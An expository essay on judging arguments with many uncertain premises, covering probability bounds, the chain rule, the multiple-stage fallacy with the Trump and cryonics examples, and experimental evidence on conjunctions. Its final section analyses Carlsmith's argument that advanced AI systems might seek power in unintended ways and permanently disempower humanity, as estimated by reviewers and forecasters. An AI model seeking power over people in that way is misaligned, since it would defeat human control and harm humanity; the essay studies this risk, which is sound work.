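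A conclusion can be fairly safe even when it rests on many uncertain premises, as long as it doesn't need all of them to be true. In another of Adams and Levine's examples, a telephone survey records 1,000 people as Democrats, and each record has a 2% chance of being wrong. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the theorem gives no assurance that all 1,000 are Democrats. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2. It is false only if at least 100 records are wrong, and since we should expect 20 errors on average, the probability of that is at most one fifth.

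Suppose a laboratory compares every pair among ten virus samples and finds a match each time. If each of the 45 results has an uncertainty of 0.1, the uncertainty of the claim that all ten samples are the same could be as high as 0.5. Most people would be far more confident than that, because they assume that the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, and every way of grouping the samples was equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty would be at most 0.02, even if each comparison were right only two-thirds of the time. But logic can't tell us whether the errors are independent, because that depends on the laboratory. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but convinces us only because of an assumption like this.

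### Solid premises and speculative ones

The advisers' case for the antiviral needs nearly all of its premises, so we need to know how probable it is that all five factual premises are true. Wallmann and Kleiter give the limits in *Degradation in Probability Logic*. The probability that n premises are all true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. It is at most the probability of the least likely premise. The table compares five solid premises with five speculative ones.

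| Chance that all five are true | Each premise at 0.95 | Each premise at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.75 | 0 |
| If independent | 0.774 | 0.078 |
| Highest possible | 0.95 | 0.6 |

If the five premises are solid, the probability that they are all true is at least 0.75, however they depend on each other. This minimum is only a little lower than the figure for independent premises. A valid argument from such premises is good evidence for its conclusion. With speculative premises there is no such minimum, because it may be impossible for all five to be true together even though each is more likely true than false.

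The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero when the premises' uncertainties add up to 1. This happens with five premises that each have a probability of 0.8, or ten at 0.9. Most people would call a claim with a probability of 0.8 well supported, so an argument can lose its guarantee even when its premises don't seem speculative. Suppes thought the theorem justified the common suspicion of elaborate arguments about politics or personal motives, even when their logic seems impeccable.

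Committees tend to overlook how unlikely it can be that several uncertain premises are all true. Suppose an expert panel votes on each premise of the antiviral proposal and accepts any it thinks more likely than not. If there are five premises, each with a probability of 0.6, the panel would accept them all and might then endorse the conclusion unanimously. But if the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is less than 8%.

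### The chain rule

Limits that run from 0 to 0.6 are too wide to be of much use. We can do better by estimating how probable each premise is on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Repeating this for more premises produces the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier premises)

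The chain rule is exact whether or not the premises are independent, because the conditional probabilities account for any dependence. The table applies the rule to the antiviral, using invented probabilities. The last column shows how many of 1,000 possible futures remain after each premise.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability that all so far are true | Futures left out of 1,000 |
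|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.6 | 0.6 | 600 |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.30 | 300 |
| Efficacy | 0.5 | 0.15 | 150 |
| Timing | 0.6 | 0.09 | 90 |
| Reach | 0.7 | 0.063 | 63 |

The probability that both threat premises are true is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the threat is real, the probability that all three plan premises are true is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability that all five are true is therefore 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063, or 6.3%. Whether 6.3% is enough to justify spending $200 million depends on how many lives are at stake.

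The 0.30 and the 0.21 are best kept separate because they call for different responses. In 700 of the 1,000 futures, the plan is unnecessary because no engineered pandemic of this kind occurs. In another 237, the pandemic occurs and the plan fails. Better evidence about the drug could change the government's view of those 237 futures, but would add little to what it knows about the 700.

The chain also shows which doubts matter most. If laboratory work made efficacy certain without changing the other figures, the probability that all five premises are true would double to 0.126. Certainty about reach would raise it only to 0.09. Adams and Levine warn that whatever makes us surer of one premise may also change the probabilities of others. For example, a drug that works well in early trials is probably more likely to be ready in time.

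We have to estimate each premise's probability assuming that all the earlier premises are true, not just the one before it. For example, most viruses released in an attack might belong to a certain family, and a drug might work on most viruses in that family, yet the drug could still fail against most of the attacks if the attackers chose resistant strains. We can safely chain "if" statements that are certain, but when they are only probable, we may learn nothing from the chain. *Inference in conditional probability logic* makes the general point that some logically valid forms of argument put no limit on the conclusion's probability when we read "if" as a conditional probability.

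### Premises that stand or fall together

Estimating each premise separately may give a very different answer. Suppose the 0.5 for release were its overall probability instead of its probability given feasibility. Because release requires feasibility, the two threat premises together would have a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.30. With the same figures for the plan, the result would be 0.105.

Dependence can also lower the result, for example when the truth of a threat premise makes a plan premise less likely. The efficacy estimate of 0.5 might be reasonable for a virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident. But an attacker who knew about the drug could design a virus to resist it, which might reduce the probability of efficacy to 0.3. The probability that all five premises are true would then be about 0.038.

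Premises can support each other too. Suppose five premises each have an overall probability of 0.6, but all depend on one undiscovered fact about biology, which is as likely to hold as not. If it holds, each premise has a probability of 0.9, and otherwise 0.3. Suppose also that the premises are independent once we know about the fact. The chance that all five are true is then:

(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.30

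This is nearly four times the 0.078 for fully independent premises. The chain rule gives the same answer. Each premise that turns out true makes the hidden fact more likely, so the conditional probabilities rise from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89. People who estimate conditional probabilities therefore have to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. This is harder than it sounds, and failing to do it is one reason that multiplying the estimates can give a misleading result.

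### Reaching the conclusion by another route

So far the figures have been about the premises. A conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false, because other routes may lead to it. If A is the claim that all the premises are true, and C is the conclusion, then:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)

The first part is the probability of being right for the reasons in the argument. The second is the probability of being right anyway.

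Suppose the advisers conclude that paying for the drug would save many lives. The probability that all five premises are true is 0.063, and if they are, the conclusion is true. But the drug might also save many lives by treating dengue, or by stopping a natural pandemic from the same family. If there is a 10% chance of this when at least one premise is false, this adds 0.1 × 0.937, or about 0.094, to the conclusion's probability, for a total of about 0.157. More than half of that total comes from outside the advisers' argument. If the chance were 30%, the total would be about 0.34.

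The 0.063 is therefore only a lower bound. In Wallmann and Kleiter's terms, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 0.063 to 1 until somebody estimates how likely the conclusion is to be true if any premise is false. A critic who shows that the premises are unlikely to all be true has shown that this argument gives the conclusion little support, but still has to explain why no other argument would support it better.

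Sometimes a conclusion can be true only if every premise is. The narrower conclusion, that the drug will sharply cut the death toll of an engineered pandemic, can't be true unless somebody makes the virus, somebody releases it, and a drug that works reaches enough people in time. A false premise refutes a conclusion only if the conclusion couldn't be true without it. Advocates often rely on the wider conclusion when someone attacks their premises and return to the narrower one when asking for money, so it helps to write down which one they mean.

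*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

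Ord and colleagues use the chain rule to estimate how likely an argument is to be sound, which requires an adequate theory, a model that is adequate given that theory, and correct calculations. To show that calculation errors alone are a serious concern, they cite studies in which staff got roughly 1–2% of hospital drug doses wrong, and another that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These are rough comparisons, since most such flaws would not overturn a paper's conclusion, but they suggest that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of the chance of serious error.

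This correction matters most when an argument yields an extreme probability. A similar chance of error might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, which is negligible. The correction applies to critics of a proposal as much as to its advocates. If a critic multiplies the probabilities of a long list of premises and gets one in a million, the chance of a mistake in the list is probably much greater than that.

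## When does multiplying the premises' probabilities mislead?

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

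Unlikely things happen, so the result alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong. Yudkowsky gives stronger evidence in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver committed the multiple-stage fallacy, making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low.

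### How the product comes out too low

To use the chain rule, Silver had to estimate Trump's chance of passing each stage assuming he had passed all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates the following spring. Someone who learns that Trump has won several primaries should revise their whole picture of the candidate and the party. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this revise too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

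Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that Trump's supporters were numerous and loyal, which would give him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that his support was shallow, which would give him a 40% chance. His chance of passing any one stage, taken by itself, is then 50%. But each success is evidence of loyal support, so it raises his chance of passing the next stage.

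| Stage | Running product at 50% each | Chance given earlier successes | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heightened scrutiny | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Winnowing | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Delegate accumulation | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Endgame | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The overall chance is 11% instead of under 2%, and once Trump has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%. The model is no evidence about Trump, because figures that fit are easy to pick when you already know the result. But it shows that someone who gives him a 50% chance of passing each stage, considered by itself, could give him either a 2% or an 11% chance of the nomination without contradiction.

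A stage may also be unnecessary because there is another way to reach the outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid that fight. Yudkowsky, writing before the convention, didn't think neglected alternatives had mattered much to Silver's forecast, but he had often seen them matter elsewhere.

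Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people prefer middling probabilities, which lets a sceptic make almost any claim look unlikely by listing many conditions for it and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a minister is 90% likely to attend a meeting tomorrow morning. A sceptic points out that she must wake up on time, be well, find the roads clear, get no urgent call from the prime minister, and so on. Each condition is nearly certain to be met, but a cautious listener might not put any of them above 80% or 90%.

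| Number of stages | Chance each stage needs for a total of 90% | Total if the listener says 90% each | Total if the listener says 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 12% | 1% |

If the argument is split into twenty stages, the listener ends up agreeing that the minister will almost certainly miss the meeting. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake, since they have learned to distrust probabilities like 99%. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to keep adding stages.

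### How much the Trump case proves

The gap between 25% and 74% is less damning than it looks, because by March people knew that Trump had passed four stages, by how much, and which rivals were left. Silver's 25% had to cover every way of passing those stages, including by a series of narrow margins.

Silver didn't keep to 50% per stage, either. According to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016), his estimate had reached 12 or 13% by late January, just before the voting began. Four stages remained, and a 50% chance at each would have given 6%.

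Silver accepted that the early forecasts were overconfident. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports his main explanation, which was that they came from educated guesses rather than a statistical model. The rival forecaster Wang (2016) agrees in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and adds that clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time. Silver thought 10 or 15% would have been a reasonable figure, as quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). Replacing the 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74%, and leaving the other four at 50%, gives only 4.6%. By Silver's later standard, then, the estimates for the early stages were also too low, so the failure to update was not the only problem.

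The case is a good illustration of how the method can go wrong. As evidence that it usually does, one election is very little.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that someone will one day revive them. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (Kaufman, 2011) listed what could go wrong in getting frozen, staying frozen and being revived. Kaufman would have paid at most about $10,000 a year for certain revival, and signing up cost about $300 a year, so signing up was worthwhile only if the odds of revival were better than 1 in 33.

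A year later, Kaufman and five other people went through a list of 24 ways cryonics could fail, and each person chose an answer before hearing the others' (Kaufman 2012, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*). The most hopeful of the six put the chance of revival at 65%, while Kaufman put it at about 1 in 1,500.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) replies to Yudkowsky point by point. The estimates were conditional, as a footnote to the original had explained. For example, the figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt was the chance of bankruptcy given that society had not collapsed. Kaufman could see no other route to success worth counting, since even physically reviving the frozen body seemed less than 0.1% likely to work. Kaufman was not a motivated sceptic either, having wanted cryonics to work and fixed the threshold for signing up before building the model.

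Kaufman conceded that an early version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which Kaufman later corrected. Kaufman also conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen all the earlier stages succeed. Kaufman had tried, for instance by giving a low probability to a revived person being too expensive to simulate, because a world that had got that far would have cheap computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained why this may not be enough. If patients do stay safely frozen for decades, there is probably a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful. Someone is then also more likely to develop the technology to revive them, so nearly every later estimate should change.

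The bus results also count against the idea that a long list forces a low answer. To reach 65% after 24 possible failures, the most hopeful person must have given each stage an average success rate of about 98%, so at least one person was willing to use extreme probabilities. Kaufman's low figure depended heavily on a single stage. Kaufman was 95% sure that current freezing methods don't preserve enough of the brain, largely because of an online comment by a neuroscientist, while the others' estimates of that risk ranged from 0% to 60%. Without that stage, Kaufman's odds would have been about 1 in 75. The six people could see from the list where they disagreed, which their totals alone would not have shown.

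For comparison, *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports a direct estimate of 5.8% from 436 people on the forecasting site Metaculus. The estimate for the same question was around 30% in 2021, so direct estimates of speculative claims aren't very stable either.

Kaufman's broader defence is that businesses use this method all the time to predict sales. A company works out what share of visitors to its website look at a product, what share of those put it in the basket, and what share of those pay. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of visitors who buy, and Kaufman says this does much better than guessing that proportion directly. This is true, but sales funnels avoid most of the problems Yudkowsky described. The company measures each share among people who have passed the earlier stages, so its figures are already conditional and nobody has to imagine that the earlier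 steps have happened. It also has data from thousands of customers, while there is no comparable record of engineered pandemics.

Neither side disputes that the chain rule is exact when the conditional probabilities are right, however many stages there are. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an argument for having many stages without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way, which is much stronger advice than a list of avoidable errors can support. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method constantly. If that recollection is right, the method can't be hopeless.

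### Inflating a claim by listing routes to it

People who want a high answer can use the same trick in reverse. Suppose an adviser lists ten ways an engineered virus might be released, including a state weapons programme, a terrorist group and a laboratory accident, and a listener gives each a 10% probability. Adding these gives 100%, which is wrong because it double-counts cases where more than one happens. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if the right figure for each route was 1%, the total should have been under 10%. Reluctance to use extreme figures leads people to overestimate remote possibilities as well as underestimate near-certain stages.

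Routes can also share a requirement. None of these ten can happen unless such a virus becomes feasible to make. If the probability of that is 0.6, the total can't exceed 0.6, however many routes are listed. This error is probably harder to catch than the sceptic's, because advocates seldom do the arithmetic. They say that there are many ways it could happen, which gives listeners the impression that one of them must happen.

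### What the experiments found

The psychological evidence begins with a result that seems to contradict Yudkowsky. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, let people choose which of two events to bet on. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the choices, all of which involved drawing marbles from a bag and, where there were several draws, putting the marble back each time:

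| Bet | Probability |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people do this because they start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. They expected this to make people too hopeful about plans, which need every step to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail in many places.

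The differences in Bar-Hillel's bets were tiny, but Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found much larger errors. Subjects estimated the chance that all three spinners in a set would stop on black. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, yet only 22.3% of subjects respected that limit for all twelve sets. When the true chance was 0.002, the average estimate was at least five times too high, even among subjects who mostly respected the limit. Subjects also gave a lower chance that at least one of the twelve sets would come up all black than their estimates for the individual sets implied.

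People are more likely to overestimate the chance that all the premises are true when the premises form a story. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both an invasion and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

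These people all combined probabilities by feel. Silver and Kaufman avoided that error by using arithmetic, but they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, whereas Bar-Hillel and Fischhoff gave their subjects the probabilities. So a listener who hears a plan as a story can be too confident in it, while a critic who multiplies guesses about the same plan can be too doubtful.

In experiments reported in *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that "unpacking" a possibility into its parts makes people think it more likely. For example, people gave a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause than to death from natural causes, though these are the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to a possibility makes it seem less likely. So a critic who lists 24 ways a plan could fail will make success seem less likely, and an adviser who lists ten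 ways a virus could escape will make the danger seem greater, even if the audience learns nothing new from either list.

A shorter description doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with some reasons left out of some diagrams. People were quite insensitive to the omissions. They should have moved the probability of the missing reasons to the branch for all other problems, but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirm that people move only part of it. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. A short list can therefore lead people to overlook what it omits, and a long list can lead them to give too much weight to what it splits up. If advocates of the antiviral mention only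 efficacy and timing, an audience that never thinks about reach may give too high an estimate.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a question makes the answer more accurate. In their study, 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated parts that could be multiplied to give it. Splitting usually helped for the six large and unfamiliar quantities. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents a year in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of less than 2. But splitting made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for yearly immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

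MacGregor and Armstrong report an improvement of about twentyfold for large quantities, but they got this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them makes more sense for ratios and gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial. They attribute the failure in the Argentine case to people being as unsure of each part as of the whole, and to errors that were not independent. Errors in the same direction compound when multiplied, so two parts that are each 20% too high give an answer 44% too high.

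Speculative premises often resemble the Argentine case. An adviser who has little idea whether an engineered pandemic will happen may have just as little idea whether anyone who could make the virus would release it. An adviser who is generally pessimistic about biotechnology will probably err in the same direction on every premise.

Evidence from forecasters is limited. People have used the method on yes-or-no questions ranging from cryonics to AI catastrophe, but *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds that most of the relevant experiments tested something else, such as splitting a series of sales figures into a trend and a seasonal pattern. It quotes a 2006 review in which Lawrence and colleagues warn that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired. The essay proposes a direct test in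 which four forecasters would make about 70 forecasts, some in stages and some not, in under six hours. The test would be well worth running, though results from forecasts that can be checked soon may be of little use for judging forecasts about technology that doesn't exist yet.

An analyst can't count on fixing poor stage estimates by asking more experts, either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-figure forecasts sometimes miss by so much that their average may not converge as more forecasts are added.

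A person who judges a many-step plan by feel will probably rate it too high, especially if each step looks likely. Experiments support this fairly well, at least for simple gambles. A person who multiplies guessed probabilities will probably get too low an answer if the list is long, if the steps share a hidden cause, or if most steps are nearly certain but the guesses are lower. The evidence for this is mostly mathematics and a few examples. If an advocate wrote the list, the product may still be too high, because the list may omit the steps most likely to fail.

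### Working rules

Some habits reduce these errors without giving up the benefits of a list:

- Estimate the whole claim directly before estimating any stage, so that the product can't influence the direct estimate.
- Before estimating a later stage, write down the most likely reason the earlier ones succeeded, and ask what else would be true in that case.
- Ask whether the conclusion could come true without each stage. If it could, estimate the other route and add it.
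- Merge neighbouring stages and estimate again. If five stages give 8% and the same argument in two stages gives 40%, some of the estimates must be wrong.
- Estimate the chance of failure separately. It should add up to 100% with the chance of success.

The most useful of these is probably the direct estimate, if people try to explain any gap between it and the multiplied figure. The invented figures for the antiviral gave a 6.3% chance that all five factual premises are true. If the same advisers had said beforehand that there was a 15% chance of an engineered pandemic in which the drug sharply cut the death toll, their two estimates would be inconsistent.

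When they review the stages, they might notice that they gave timing 0.6 and reach 0.7 without considering what else would happen if the drug worked. Other governments and companies would probably invest in it, which might justify raising those figures to 0.8 and 0.9. The product would then be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 11%. They might also realise that they reached their direct estimate of 15% by picturing an outbreak and a successful rescue, and forgot their own 70% chance that no such pandemic happens. That would be a reason to lower the estimate. If they still can't explain the difference, they should give the minister both figures.

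## What came of judging the argument for AI catastrophe premise by premise?

Premise-by-premise analysis has been tested unusually thoroughly in the debate over whether advanced AI could permanently take power from humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. Over the next two years, reviewers and forecasters assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, so we can see which ones they disagreed about.

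### Six premises and a product

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

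| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
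| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. All six are threat premises, and the report deliberately leaves open what anyone should do about the threat.

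Carlsmith was least sure about alignment difficulty. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and developers would test for visible power-seeking and have strong reasons not to release a system they distrusted. He put the probability of disempowerment at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humans losing all power, and governments might act in time.

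Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. He merged the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways things could go well. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

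Carlsmith's original 5% estimate is best read as one careful person's opinion in 2021, because it was never stable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A range that wide doesn't require extreme estimates, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and by May 2022 it was above 10%.

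### What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

A dozen reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%. Their estimates for each premise show why they disagreed, which the totals alone would not. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, agreed with Carlsmith's 65% for timelines but arrived at 30% overall, almost six times Carlsmith's total. Lifland put disempowerment at 80%, twice Carlsmith's estimate, and alignment difficulty at 75%, nearly twice Carlsmith's. Smaller differences over incentives and high-impact failures account for the rest of the gap.

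The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked about the premises in a survey of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting questions that mostly resolve within a year or two. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. The table uses their median answers from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
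|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 10%, close to his 14%. Most of the disagreement was about what would follow. Carlsmith gave such damage a 40% chance of leading to total disempowerment, while the superforecasters gave it 5%. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but that is largely an ethical question, and forecasting skill is little help in answering it.

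When the superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This doesn't show that any of them made a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises:

| Person | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
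| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Each person multiplies correctly, and their median probability that both premises are true is 16%. But multiplying the medians for the two premises gives 4%, which is only Cal's answer. If Cal had said 80% both times, the medians would multiply to 64% while the median overall answer stayed at 16%, so multiplying medians can give a figure that is too low or too high. Some superforecasters may also have given direct answers that didn't match their answers on the premises, as people often do. Whichever explains the gap, the 1% is the better summary of the group's opinion, and the 0.2% is useful mainly for seeing which premises lowered it.

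The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as humans across the board) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This is compatible with the 1% estimate because it covers another 130 years, assumes that AGI arrives and doesn't require Carlsmith's particular premises. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so this route adds 0.4 × 0.06, or 2.4%, to their overall risk by 2200. A newspaper could accurately report the superforecasters' estimate of the risk as 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6%, depending on the question.

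Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their view. He hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much a record on short-range questions should count in predicting events decades away. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to people with no forecasting record.

### Is survival the conjunctive outcome?

The 77% came from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the three-premise version, gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and thought even the product was a little low, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover.

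Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe depend on all six premises being true, so a single false premise is enough for survival. Soares thought instead that humanity survives only if many things go right: someone has to work out how to align powerful systems, every developer has to use the method, and everyone has to avoid fatal mistakes afterwards.

The two descriptions can be logically equivalent, because "not all of these premises are true" means the same as "at least one of them is false". But the wording can obscure what would have to happen for a premise to be false. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, so it is false only if every deployed system avoids doing so. If a hundred systems each had an independent 1% chance of failing in this way, the chance that at least one would fail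 would be 63%. Someone who pictures a single typical system could easily give the premise a probability that is much too low.

Lifland made a similar complaint and suggested estimating the chance of reaching a state in which nobody will ever deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but he thought that starting from a good future would bring in too many other problems, including people misusing well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. That is a good reason to keep the original question, but it doesn't remove the worry about "some". The easiest remedy is to ask about the number of systems and developers before asking for the fourth probability.

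In most of his other replies to Soares, Carlsmith asked about the reasoning behind the figures. He asked how they would change if AGI arrived after 2070, and Soares said the odds would be much better. The two also disagreed about how suddenly AI's abilities would grow. Soares argued that an AI that was 90% of the way to understanding how to build microscopic machines would not have 90% of the impact of one that could build them. Carlsmith answered that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved over many years. If dangerous abilities grow that gradually, several premises become less likely at once, including high-impact failures and disempowerment, because people have time to notice failures and correct them.

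One analyst looked for this kind of link in the reviewers' answers. Six premises make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave a higher figure for one premise also tended to give a higher figure for the other. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, that many positive correlations would turn up only 0.4% of the time. But the analyst advised putting almost no trust in this calculation. The correlations aren't independent, and there were only about a dozen reviewers, one of whom the analyst left out. Because Soares had answered fewer questions, the analyst split those answers into equal parts, which adds to the correlation. The analyst also admitted that they might not have included a result that pointed the other way.

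A link between people's answers may also mean only that some reviewers are gloomier than others, not that the events themselves are linked. The superforecasters don't fit the pattern, since they gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had never properly listened to each other. Their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

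The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which members of opposing groups had to summarise each other's views. Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change somebody's mind, usually by 2030. Everybody gave quick forecasts on 33 of these and more careful ones on four.

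The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the study, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, a chatbot model released that March, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. The study defined catastrophe as extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of population or the economy. Carlsmith would count a world in which people lived comfortably but had lost all power as a catastrophe, and this study would not, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

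The two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because of misunderstanding, since each could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. One concerned participant, identified only as Yael, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Soares's objection to Carlsmith raises the same disagreement, which two months of discussion did not resolve.

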